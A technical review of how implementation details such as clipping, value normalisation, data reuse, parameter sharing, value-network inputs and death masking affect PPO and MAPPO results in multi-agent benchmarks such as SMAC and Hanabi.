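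Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clip from PPO's objective and searched for the best additions to use without it. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It roughly matched standard PPO on Humanoid, came fairly close on Hopper and was clearly worse on Walker2d. In the original PPO paper, the average score collapsed without the clip. Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement. The learning rates they selected for the policy without clipping were five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO, and smaller steps, like the clip, keep the new policy near the old one.

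Clipping doesn't strictly limit the policy ratio. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and the step can push a ratio past the limit. Once a ratio passes the limit, clipping removes its gradient but doesn't pull it back. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded $1+\epsilon$. The additions also changed how the KL divergence between successive policies developed during training. It tended to rise without them, but with them it peaked halfway through and then fell.

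### Which choices matter most?

PPO has many more open choices than these. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, implemented more than 50 such choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They first checked that the program gave results similar to the PPO paper's when they set every choice as in OpenAI Baselines.

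If a researcher sets all of these choices at random, at least one is usually bad enough to prevent learning. Changing only one can mislead, because a new batch size, for example, may need a new learning rate. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore sorted the choices into eight groups whose members seemed likely to interact. For each group, they drew its settings and the learning rate at random and kept everything else at values known to work. For each setting, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly the best score a researcher could expect from 20 random configurations of the other choices in the group.

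Papers rarely mention the size of the initial weights in the policy's last layer, but it was one of the most influential choices. Making these weights smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on the observation, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making them 100 times smaller than usual. Rescaling observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. The learning rate and the discount factor also had strong effects, while the choice between the optimisers Adam and RMSprop made little difference.

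Some implementation choices helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues were not sure why. The clipped value loss from OpenAI Baselines, a well-known program, lowered performance at every threshold they tried.

The algorithm's definition still affected performance. With the other choices controlled, PPO's objective beat the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. This doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, because TRPO was not among the alternatives, but it does rule out the stronger claim that only the code matters.

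The studies disagree about individual details. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with ReLU or leaky ReLU as the activation function (the nonlinear step between network layers), whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues found tanh best and ReLU worst. Andrychowicz and colleagues also saw little effect from rescaling advantages within each small batch, but *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2020) found that on some tasks a plain PPO learned nothing until it had both rescaled advantages and a learning rate that fell during training. This second disagreement may be due to different starting points. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied a configuration that already worked well, in which other settings could make up for the missing one, while Rao and colleagues started with a version that had few settings that could do so.

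### Are today's PPO libraries interchangeable?

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether well-maintained public libraries have removed most of these differences. They ran PPO from OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou on 56 Atari video games with the same hyperparameters, training five agents per library on each game.

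Half of the runs in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines scored above a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% in RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced the library's low scores to a misleading code example in its repository. Such an example could realistically lead to weak baselines, because a researcher who needs PPO only for comparison is likely to start from it.

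The three stronger libraries performed about equally overall, but their scores differed significantly on nine of the 56 games. Testing 56 games at the 5% level would produce about three significant differences by chance, but the differences on at least four of the nine games are much too large to be due to chance. On Atlantis, OpenAI Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, compared with 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL.

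Hundal and colleagues then tested possible causes by changing one at a time and rerunning the tests. Differences in how the programs clipped and averaged gradients explained none of the discrepancies. The limit on episode length explained the discrepancies in three of the nine games. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ended each episode after 108,000 frames, while OpenAI Baselines allowed longer ones. With the same limit, OpenAI Baselines' score on Atlantis fell to 0.85 million. When Hundal and colleagues reported the remaining discrepancies, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies that could account for the other six games.

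An episode limit is part of the task rather than part of PPO, so it falls into Castro's gap between formalism and benchmark. Castro gives another example from Atari games with several lives, where a program can end the training episode when the player loses a life or when the game is over. By default, the libraries CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it when a life is lost, while Dopamine and Gymnasium wait until the game is over. Castro trained DQN, a single-agent Q-learning algorithm, under both rules and found that the choice can have a large effect on the score. The number of frames for which the program repeats each action and the number of recent frames it feeds to the network can also have a large effect.

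Such differences can change a paper's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of the DDPG experiments by Islam and colleagues, using the Stable Baselines3 version of DDPG. The largest batch size was again the best, but the largest network no longer beat every smaller one, and leaving rewards unscaled no longer beat scaling them. Two of the three recommendations therefore depended on the codebase. Hundal and colleagues also identified 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable.

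### What carries over to many agents

IPPO and MAPPO involve all the implementation choices that PPO leaves open, plus others such as parameter sharing and the value network's input. The single-agent results therefore make it plausible that differences in code alone could produce gaps as large as the one between the two published IPPO scores on MMM2, though they don't show that this happened. The experimental designs carry over more directly. A multi-agent researcher can copy the four-way comparison of Engstrom and colleagues by testing the old and new algorithms each with and without the new one's additions.

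Individual recommendations carry over less well to multi-agent settings. Yu and colleagues write that common single-agent practices for implementing and tuning PPO often give poor results with several agents, and suggest this is one reason multi-agent researchers had rarely used it. They kept some of those practices, including generalised advantage estimation and advantage rescaling. They also kept the clipped value loss, which Andrychowicz and colleagues advise against.

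Some single-agent advice has no exact counterpart in SMAC. The robots in these studies have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, and several of the most useful settings control how widely the first actions spread around zero. A StarCraft unit chooses from a list of separate actions, so small weights in the last layer would make all of them about equally likely at the start, which is a different kind of exploration.

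QMIX needs its own experiments because a detail that helps one family of algorithms can harm another. Rao and colleagues found that rescaling observations helped TRPO but hurt TD3 and SAC. They suspected the cause was the replay buffer that TD3 and SAC, like QMIX, learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser mattered little for PPO-style training, but Castro cites earlier work in which replacing RMSprop with Adam significantly improved DQN.

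Single-agent advice fails most clearly on how often to reuse data. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that several passes over each batch were crucial for learning from limited experience, and Engstrom and colleagues used ten. But Yu and colleagues found that with many agents, extra passes can lower MAPPO's score. Non-stationarity is a likely reason, since every pass changes all the agents' policies. PPO clips each agent's probability ratio separately, but the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. If eight agents each raise the probability of their chosen action by 20%, which is within the usual limit, the joint action becomes $1.2^8 \approx 4.3$ times as likely as it was when the agents collected the data.

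## Which training settings decide how well MAPPO performs?

Yu and colleagues studied five factors they had found especially influential in MAPPO: value normalisation, the value network's input, data reuse, clipping and batch size. The input determines what information the value network receives, while the other four determine how MAPPO learns from its experience.

The study varied one factor at a time and reported most results as learning curves, which show clear trends but give few exact numbers. This design also doesn't measure how the factors interact. For example, the best number of passes over a batch may depend on the learning rate.

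### Value normalisation

The value network learns to predict returns, which change a great deal as the team improves. In Spread, an MPE task in which the agents must cover a set of landmarks, returns range from below −200 to 0. If the network trains on raw returns, its average target may move by more than a hundred points.

Value normalisation gives the network a standardised target instead. If $\hat{R}_t$ is the return that the network should predict at time $t$, the new target is

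$$y_t = \frac{\hat{R}_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the returns' mean and standard deviation. A common way to maintain them is to update two averages after each batch:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\mu + \beta\,\text{mean}(\hat{R}), \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\nu + \beta\,\text{mean}(\hat{R}^2), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

The small number $\beta$ sets how much the newest batch counts. The network's output $v(s_t)$ is now in standardised units, but rewards are still in the original ones. Before computing advantages with GAE, the program therefore has to restore the scale:

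$$V(s_t) = \sigma\, v(s_t) + \mu$$

If returns on Spread average −150 with a standard deviation of 40 early in training, a return of −190 becomes a target of −1, and a return of −110 becomes +1. Once the team has improved and returns average −30 with a standard deviation of 15, a return of −45 becomes −1, so the targets stay about the same size throughout training.

Suppose that, in the early phase, the network outputs 0.25 for the current state and 0.30 for the next one, and the reward in between is −3. In the original units the two predictions are −140 and −138, so the one-step surprise is $-3 + 0.99 \times (-138) + 140 = 0.38$, which means the step went slightly better than expected. Without the conversion, the result would be $-3 + 0.99 \times 0.30 - 0.25 \approx -2.95$, and the same step would look clearly worse than expected.

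When the statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, the same network output stands for a different prediction. The pseudocode that Yu, Velu and colleagues give in *Supplementary Materials of The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* corrects for this with a method called PopArt. If the last layer computes $v = w \cdot h + b$ and the statistics change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, PopArt replaces $w$ by $w\sigma/\sigma'$ and $b$ by $(\sigma b + \mu - \mu')/\sigma'$, which leaves the predictions in original units unchanged.

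Yu and colleagues found that value normalisation was critical to strong performance on Spread. On several SMAC maps, it either raised the final win rate or made the runs more consistent, and it never hurt performance. It may hurt in other settings, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rescaling the value targets significantly hurt single-agent PPO on Walker2d.

Part of the benefit of value normalisation may come from its interaction with the clipped value loss, which MAPPO also uses. If clipping limits changes in the predicted value to 0.2 per batch on raw returns, a prediction that starts near 0 would need roughly 750 batches to reach −150. If the returns are standardised and their standard deviation is 40, the same limit allows changes of 8 points, so the prediction can reach −150 about 40 times faster. A researcher who copies MAPPO's value clipping but not its normalisation could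 therefore end up with a worse value network than one who copies neither.

### How often to reuse a batch

PPO makes one or more passes, called epochs, over each batch of experience. In each epoch, it can take one gradient step on the whole batch, or split the batch into minibatches and take a step on each. The number of gradient steps per batch is the number of epochs times the number of minibatches.

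Yu and colleagues write that single-agent work on simulated robots commonly splits a batch into 32 or 64 minibatches and trains for tens of epochs. On the hardest SMAC maps, they mostly used five epochs without splitting the batch, which makes five gradient steps. A researcher who carried over single-agent settings of ten epochs and 32 minibatches would take 320 steps on the same data, 64 times as many.

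Splitting a batch into minibatches also makes each gradient update noisier. On SMAC, MAPPO collected 3,200 time steps per batch, which gives 32,000 samples on a map with ten agents. With 32 minibatches, each gradient would use 1,000 of them. If the samples were independent, the gradient's random error would be $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as large as with the full batch.

Yu and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 15 epochs on SMAC. MAPPO did well with 5 or 10, but it consistently learned a worse policy with 15 and did particularly poorly on MMM2 and corridor. They also compared 1, 2 and 4 minibatches. A single minibatch was best on 22 of 23 maps, and MAPPO failed with four on every map they selected for the comparison.

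In the particle environments, a similar pattern appeared only on the harder task, Spread, where fewer epochs and no splitting worked best. On the two simplest tasks, every setting reached the same final performance, and 15 epochs reached it sooner. Easy tasks are therefore a poor basis for choosing the number of epochs, because a researcher who tuned MAPPO on one of them might reasonably pick 15 and then get a weak baseline on MMM2.

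Yu and colleagues suggest that non-stationarity is the cause. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't test it directly. The minibatch comparison is especially hard to interpret, because going from one minibatch to four quadruples the number of gradient steps and cuts the data behind each step to a quarter. The epoch comparison changes only the number of steps, so it's better evidence that too much reuse is harmful in itself.

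Yu and colleagues advise using at most 10 epochs on difficult tasks and 15 on easy ones, and avoiding minibatches. But they used 15 epochs and two minibatches in all six of their football drills, and MAPPO still beat QMIX by a wide margin in every one.

### Clipping strength

The clipping parameter $\epsilon$ also limits how much the policies change per batch. Yu and colleagues compared values from 0.05 to 0.5 on SMAC. At 0.05, learning was slower on several maps, including MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but the final win rates were consistently high and varied less between runs. At 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the final results were often worse. Single-agent work usually uses 0.2, but Yu and colleagues recommend a lower value.

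One possible reason is that the agents' changes compound. If all $n$ agents go to the limit, the joint action becomes $(1+\epsilon)^n$ times as likely:

| Agents | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 27 | 3.7 | 137 | about 57,000 |

The real change is usually smaller, because some agents' actions become less likely while others' become more likely. It can also be larger, because clipping doesn't strictly bound the ratio. The clip has no effect at the first gradient step on a batch, so with five steps per batch it can act on only four.

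If compounding were the main consideration, the maps with the most agents should need the smallest $\epsilon$. The settings that Yu and colleagues adopted for their main results don't follow this pattern:

| Map | Agents | Epochs | Minibatches | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 15 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 | 15 | 1 | 0.05 |
| corridor | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
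| MMM2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

"The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games" recommends keeping the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ below 0.2, but it lists a value of exactly 0.2 for 19 of its 22 StarCraft maps, including the one with 27 agents. MMM2 and corridor, where MAPPO won about 90% and 100% of games, are also among the 19. The reason may have been speed, since training was limited to 10 million steps and a small $\epsilon$ slows learning.

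The table also suggests that the number of epochs and the clipping strength can partly substitute for each other. All three maps with $\epsilon = 0.05$ use 10 or 15 epochs, and every map with five epochs uses $\epsilon = 0.2$. Both settings control how far the policies move on one batch, so it may be enough to either use fewer epochs or clip more strongly. A paper that reports only "MAPPO with a clip of 0.2" therefore leaves out the number of epochs, which readers also need to know.

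Another limitation of the clipping experiment is that Yu and colleagues used the same $\epsilon$ to clip the policy and the value loss. A large $\epsilon$ loosens both limits, so we can't tell from the learning curves which of the two changes lowered performance.

### Batch size and parameter sharing

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but for independent samples, making the batch four times as large only halves the random error. It also uses four times as much experience per update. A budget of 10 million steps allows 3,125 policy updates with batches of 3,200 steps, but only 781 with batches of 12,800.

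Yu and colleagues varied MAPPO's batch size on SMAC and in Google Research Football. They measured the final win rate and the number of time steps needed to reach a strong win rate, set at 80% or 90% on SMAC and 60% in football. In nearly all cases, final performance was poor when the batch was smaller than a critical size. Increasing the batch beyond that size often brought no further gain and could mean that learning took more time steps. Yu and colleagues advise starting with a large batch to get the best final performance, then tuning its size to reduce the number of time steps needed.

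The critical batch size varies between tasks, so no single default suits them all. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues collected 3,200 time steps per batch on SMAC and in the particle environments, 10,000 or 50,000 in football, and 100,000 in Hanabi.

Batch size is also easy to change by accident. The 3,200 steps on SMAC come from eight copies of the game running in parallel for 400 steps each. If someone with a smaller computer ran only one copy and changed nothing else, the batch would shrink to 400 steps, even though they hadn't touched any setting labeled "batch size".

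Parameter sharing affects the amount of data too. When ten agents share a network, every time step gives it ten samples. When each agent has its own network, each network gets one. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO both ways on ten SMAC maps, with six seeds per map. These are the median win rates, in per cent, on five of them:

| Map | Shared networks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 80.4 |
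| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 11.4 |

Papoudakis and colleagues left open why their MAPPO won almost no battles on MMM2 or corridor after they turned off parameter sharing and standardised the rewards. When Yu and colleagues used separate networks, MAPPO also collapsed on MMM2 but still won 82.2% of battles on corridor. Separate networks can therefore probably account for most of the earlier collapse on MMM2. On corridor, something else must have contributed, either the change in rewards or another difference between the two codebases.

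### Advantage normalisation

PPO programs usually rescale the advantages in each batch to mean zero and standard deviation one. With several agents, the program can compute both over the whole team or separately for each agent. Yu and colleagues used advantage normalisation but didn't include it among their five factors.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, compared the two options in teams of language models. They didn't use MAPPO. Their starting point was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that has no value network. The team makes $N$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ ends with a single reward $R^i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then gives every action in an attempt the same advantage:

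$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ rewards. Because not every agent in a team acts in every attempt, Feng and colleagues replaced them with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, which they computed only over the steps at which agent $k$ acted.

They showed that with shared statistics, the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient is approximately proportional to

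$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The approximation omits a term for the correlation between rewards and the direction of the gradient, which the paper describes as usually much smaller. With per-agent statistics, the factor is exactly 1.

Suppose a team makes ten attempts at a question and nine succeed, so $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. The search agent acts once in the failed attempt and once in one of the successful ones, so $\mu_k = 0.5$ and $\sigma_k = 0.5$, and the factor is $(0.25 + 0.16)/0.09 \approx 4.6$. With shared statistics, the agent's advantages are +0.33 for the success and −3 for the failure, so training mostly pushes it away from what it did in the failed attempt. With its own statistics, they are +1 and −1.

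One of their experiments used a team of three that answered questions with the help of a search tool. A verifier decided whether the team needed more evidence, a search agent looked for it, and an answer agent wrote the reply. The scores are average accuracies in per cent over 16 attempts per question:

| Language model | Parameters | Shared statistics | Per-agent statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
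| Qwen2.5-3B | separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues summarise the search results as a relative gain of 15.2%. Most of it comes from the last row, where the team trained with shared statistics had learned to stop calling the search agent. In the other three rows, the gain was between 1 and 2.4 points. On mathematics problems, with a team of two, it was between 2.2 and 4.5 points.

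They also tested which of the two statistics matters more. Using a per-agent mean with the shared standard deviation raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, and using a per-agent standard deviation with the shared mean raised it to 42.9. But they ran this test only in the configuration from the last row, so it shows what prevents that failure but not how much each per-agent statistic helps in general.

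The problem is probably milder in MAPPO. Its value network predicts a return for each situation, and if the predictions are good, every agent's advantages already average close to zero, though their spread can still differ between agents. A medical unit and a soldier on MMM2 may well have advantages of very different sizes, and with shared statistics the larger ones dominate the training of a shared network. Per-agent statistics may also have a drawback, because they enlarge the advantages of an agent whose actions hardly matter, and these may be mostly noise. PyTorch's *MAPPOLoss*, a ready-made component for training MAPPO, uses per-agent statistics by default, so two programs that both "normalise advantages" may normalise them differently.

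### GAE and input scaling in a competitive game

Yu and colleagues used GAE and rescaled the networks' inputs in every environment, and their ablations described above did not test MAPPO without them. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) provides some evidence on these two choices. Singh trained two PPO agents against each other in a game about claiming tiles on a ten-by-ten grid. The first version, which had several bugs, won 26.8% of games against an opponent that moved at random, and the corrected version averaged 77.1%.

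Singh then removed one correction at a time. Without GAE, the win rate was 9.6%, and without input scaling it was 12.6%. Without the extra reward for winning the game, it was 87.1%.

Each of these figures comes from a single run, whereas the corrected version was run ten times, with win rates from 55.7% to 93.9%. The result without the extra reward is within that range, 10 points above the ten-run average but almost 7 points below the corrected version's result with the same seed, so it isn't reliable evidence of whether the extra reward helps. The two low results are so far below the range that chance is an unlikely explanation, although one run of each isn't enough to tell how often such a failure happens.

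Singh's explanation of why GAE matters is also doubtful. Without GAE, the discount factor shrinks the effect of the final outcome on the first of 250 steps to $0.99^{249} \approx 0.08$, and Singh argues that early moves then get almost no learning signal. But GAE shrinks the weight of later prediction errors even faster, by a factor of $0.99 \times 0.95$ per step. GAE more likely helps because the value network can carry information about the outcome back to earlier states, and because the advantages are less noisy.

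### Default settings in current code

Many researchers who need MAPPO only as a baseline start from an existing library, and the defaults differ between libraries. CleanMARL's *Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* documents short, self-contained MAPPO programs. The small library rlox, documented by riserally, also includes MAPPO. skrl's *Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO)* covers the version in which each agent has its own value network. Ray's RLlib provides a general PPO program with defaults that resemble those usually used for single-agent PPO.

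The first row of the table gives Yu and colleagues' recommendations. A dash means the table gives no default for that setting.

| Source | Algorithm | Epochs | Minibatches | $\epsilon$ | Value normalisation | Experience per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | MAPPO | up to 10 (hard) or 15 (easy) | 1 | below 0.2 | on | large, then tuned |
| CleanMARL | MAPPO | 3 | – | 0.2 | off | 3 episodes |
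| PyTorch | MAPPO | – | – | 0.2 | off | – |
| riserally | MAPPO | 5 | – | 0.2 | – | 128 steps per environment |
| skrl | IPPO | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | off | 16 steps per environment |
| Ray | PPO | 30 | about 31 | 0.3 | – | 4,000 steps |

The value of $\epsilon$ is the least worrying departure, since Yu and colleagues used 0.2 on most maps. Value normalisation is a more serious one. PyTorch's developers call it "load-bearing on SMAC", a stronger claim than Yu and colleagues made about those maps, but leave it off by default. CleanMARL leaves the normalisation of rewards, returns and advantages off by default. Its batches contain only three episodes, or 180 steps if each battle lasts 60, compared with the 3,200 steps that Yu and colleagues used. Unless the user turns on sharing, rlox gives each agent its own policy network, which lowered MAPPO's score by more than 75 points on MMM2 when Yu and colleagues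 tested it.

RLlib's defaults lead to about 940 gradient steps per batch, compared with five to ten in the MAPPO settings for the hardest SMAC maps, although RLlib's PPO also penalizes KL divergence from the old policy, which partly limits how much the policy changes. Its default for $\lambda$ is 1, the value Singh used to remove GAE. These defaults matter for multi-agent work because other libraries build on RLlib. For example, according to MARLlib's *Proximal Policy Optimization Family*, MARLlib's IPPO is RLlib's PPO with a modified gradient-descent loop, though MARLlib keeps its own hyperparameter files.

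MAPPO's original developers write in their user notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, that many papers "do not reproduce the mappo results correctly", and suggest that their own rough description of the hyperparameters is probably to blame. They have since published a training script for each map, and they urge users to check the number of parallel environments, the episode length, the epochs, the minibatches and the clipping before running anything.

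## What should MAPPO's value network see, and how should dead agents be handled?

Yu and colleagues found five factors especially influential. Of these, the value network's input has the most effect on which algorithm a paper has actually tested. MAPPO's definition requires only that this network receive global information during training. Implementations supply that information in several ways, and they also differ in what the network receives after an agent dies.

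### Four kinds of global input

Earlier papers mostly used one of two inputs. Lowe and colleagues joined the local observations of all the agents, while many SMAC papers used the state that the environment provides. Yu and colleagues added two more, both of which depend on the agent whose return the network is predicting. On a SMAC map, the four inputs compare as follows:

| Input | Contents | Omits | Repeats |
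|---|---|---|---|
| Joined observations (CL) | Every agent's local observation | Anything outside all the agents' sight | Units that several agents can see |
| Environment-provided state (EP) | Health, shields and distance from the map's centre for every unit, and allies' weapon cooldowns | The agent's ID, its available moves and attacks, its distances to other units | Nothing |
| Agent-specific state (AS) | The environment's state plus the agent's own observation | Little of importance | Features found in both parts |
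| Pruned agent-specific state (FP) | The same, without the overlap | Little of importance | Nothing |

Joined observations grow fastest with team size. On 27m_vs_30m, each Marine's observation has room for 56 other units, so joining 27 observations gives 1,512 unit descriptions for a battle with 57 units. On 3s_vs_5z, joining three observations gives 21 descriptions for a battle with eight units.

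Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO with each input. Joined observations were ineffective, particularly on maps with many agents. The environment's state did better but fell short on the harder maps, probably because it lacks the agent's local information. Both agent-specific inputs did well, and pruning helped on only a few maps. The median final win rate differed most on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where it was 84.4% with pruning and 63.3% without. Even this difference is uncertain, because the standard deviations over six seeds were 34.0 and 19.2 points.

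Even within this paper, the input to MAPPO's value network varies by environment. The particle environments provide no global state, so the network receives the agents' observations joined together. In Hanabi, it receives the player's observation plus the player's own hidden cards.

Later work adds further variants. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives example code for a MAPPO value network that receives only the global state, without an agent identifier. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which simulates Europe's power sector, uses joined observations but gives the network a separate output for each agent. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) applies the name "IPPO" to agents with separate policies whose value networks receive the global state. By Yu and colleagues' definitions, that algorithm is MAPPO without parameter sharing.

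These choices affect how readers should interpret a baseline. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, report that their new method improved on MAPPO by 12.60% and on IPPO by 10.29%, which suggests that MAPPO was the weaker baseline. Their global state combines the observations from all the intersections, which is the kind of input that did worst on SMAC, so MAPPO's weaker result may be due more to this input than to global information being unhelpful for controlling traffic lights.

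### After an agent dies

A SMAC battle continues after a unit dies, and the dead agent still receives the team's reward. On most maps, agents are dead for about 20% of the time steps in a batch. A dead agent's local observation consists of zeros apart from its ID, but the rest of the value network's input still describes the ongoing battle. Yu and colleagues compared four ways to handle these steps:

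- leave the input unchanged
- replace it with zeros and the agent's ID, which they call death masking
- replace it with zeros alone
- drop the steps after death, and add the later rewards to the agent's last one

Death masking led to significantly more wins than leaving the input unchanged or dropping the steps. It also lowered the value network's training error on the vast majority of maps. Keeping the ID mattered on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the team has two types of unit with different roles. Without an ID, the network has to predict the same return for a dead Stalker as for a dead Zealot.

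Yu and colleagues attribute the benefit of masking to the unusual inputs that a death creates. The dead agent's own features become zero while the others keep changing, so the network receives many different inputs of a kind it rarely trains on. It is likely to predict values poorly for these inputs, and training on them may also worsen its predictions for living agents. With masking, the network has to learn only one number for each agent, the average return after that agent's death. Errors in this number also affect living agents, because GAE uses the prediction for the next state to evaluate an agent's last actions before death.

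The drawback of masking is that it removes information about how the battle is going. Suppose that after an agent dies, its team wins half the time and earns 10 more points, and otherwise earns nothing. The masked prediction is about 5 whether the team is winning or losing. If the team is clearly winning, the predicted return therefore falls from almost 10 to 5 when the agent dies, which makes the agent's last action look worse than it was. GAE corrects only part of this error when the reward for victory arrives. The experiments suggest that the benefit of simpler inputs outweighs this drawback on SMAC, but it might not in a game where agents die early and the outcome afterwards varies widely.

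Dropping the dead steps is correct in theory. If the agent dies at step $d$ and the battle ends at step $T$, its last reward becomes

$$R_d = \sum_{t=d}^{T} \gamma^{t-d} r_t$$

This sum is noisy because it gives the agent's final action much of the credit or blame for what its teammates do later. A reward 30 steps after the death has a weight of $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$, whereas GAE would give a TD error that far ahead a weight of about 0.16. Dropping the steps after death without adding the later rewards is worse, because an agent that sacrifices itself to win the battle then gets no credit for the victory.

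Other implementations mix these options. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Llanes, Jensen and Coogan, 2026) trains robot teams with MAPPO in tasks where an agent can become inactive partway through, for example after a collision. It masks the inputs and keeps the ID, but adds a flag that shows whether the agent is active. Unlike Yu and colleagues' version, it also stops GAE from using value predictions once the agent is inactive.

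### Deaths, endings and time limits

Several events, including an agent's death, can interrupt the stream of experience, and each needs its own value target. The table gives one-step targets, the simplest version. $V(\mathbf{0}_a)$ is the value network's prediction for a masked input with agent $a$'s ID.

| Event | Value target |
|---|---|
| The battle continues | $r + \gamma V(s')$ |
| One side wins | $r$ |
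| The agent dies, with death masking | $r + \gamma V(\mathbf{0}_a)$ |
| The agent dies, and the program drops its later steps | $R_d$ |
| Time runs out, and the rules count this as a result | $r$ |
| Time runs out only because the program stops the simulation | $r + \gamma V(s')$ |

Whether the task continues or ends can change the value target a lot. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0 and a predicted next-state value of 8, the target is 7.92 if the task continues and 0 if it ends. Suppose a warehouse simulation stops after 500 steps for convenience, although real robots would keep working. If the program treats the stop as a true ending, the value network learns that a well-placed team is worth almost nothing near step 500. The target must also include the predicted value of the next state when a training batch ends mid-battle, as MAPPO's 400-step stretches on SMAC can.

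In SMAC, running out of time counts as a failure to win, so the limit is part of the task. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces a battle simulator that also scores timeouts. The team with more of its health left wins, and a tie counts as a loss for the learning team. With limits like these, $r$ alone is the right target at the timeout, but the value of a position depends on how much time remains. Unless the value network receives a clock as input or can keep track of time itself, it has to average over early and late versions of the same position.

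Code often uses one "done" flag for all these events. For example, the textbook's code for Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG algorithm multiplies the predicted future value by $1 - \text{done}$, which is correct only if the environment sets the flag solely for true endings. Such details can change a baseline's score, as the episode limits did in Hundal and colleagues' Atari comparison.

### Agent identity and memory

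With parameter sharing, the network treats any two agents with the same input identically. Adding the agent's ID removes this restriction at little cost. If the ID is a vector $e_i$ with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the first layer of the network computes

$$W x + U e_i$$

where $x$ is the rest of the input. The product $U e_i$ is simply column $i$ of $U$, so each agent gets its own learned offset while all the other weights remain shared.

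Separate networks let agents differ more, but they lowered MAPPO's scores on SMAC, most sharply on MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Yu and colleagues found a median win rate of 37.8% with separate networks and 84.4% with shared ones. On the easy map 2s3z, the rates were 99.1% and 100%.

The name "MAPPO" also doesn't specify whether the networks have memory. A feedforward network bases its output on the current input, or on a few recent inputs joined together. A recurrent network also keeps a summary of the past, called a hidden state, so a soldier can still react to an enemy that has just moved out of sight. The code of Yu and colleagues supports both types. For recurrent networks, it splits each stretch of experience into shorter chunks and starts each chunk from the hidden state saved during the game. Chunk length limits how far back the network can learn to connect events. The saved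 hidden states also become outdated over repeated passes through a batch, because the network has been updated since it produced them.

Recurrence wasn't among the five factors Yu and colleagues analysed, and later papers differ on it. Lee and colleagues use recurrent networks for both IPPO and MAPPO, whereas Llanes and colleagues use a feedforward value network.

### Does global information help?

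On most SMAC maps, Yu and colleagues' IPPO performed about as well as their MAPPO with either agent-specific input. The main exception was 27m_vs_30m, where IPPO's median win rate was 69.5% and MAPPO's was 93.8% with the pruned state. The two algorithms also performed differently in Hanabi, where the highest possible score is 25. Yu and colleagues trained at least three seeds for each number of players in that game.

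| Players | MAPPO, average | IPPO, average | MAPPO, best seed | IPPO, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 24.23 | 24.19 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 24.01 | 23.87 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.71 | 23.06 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 23.16 | 22.54 |

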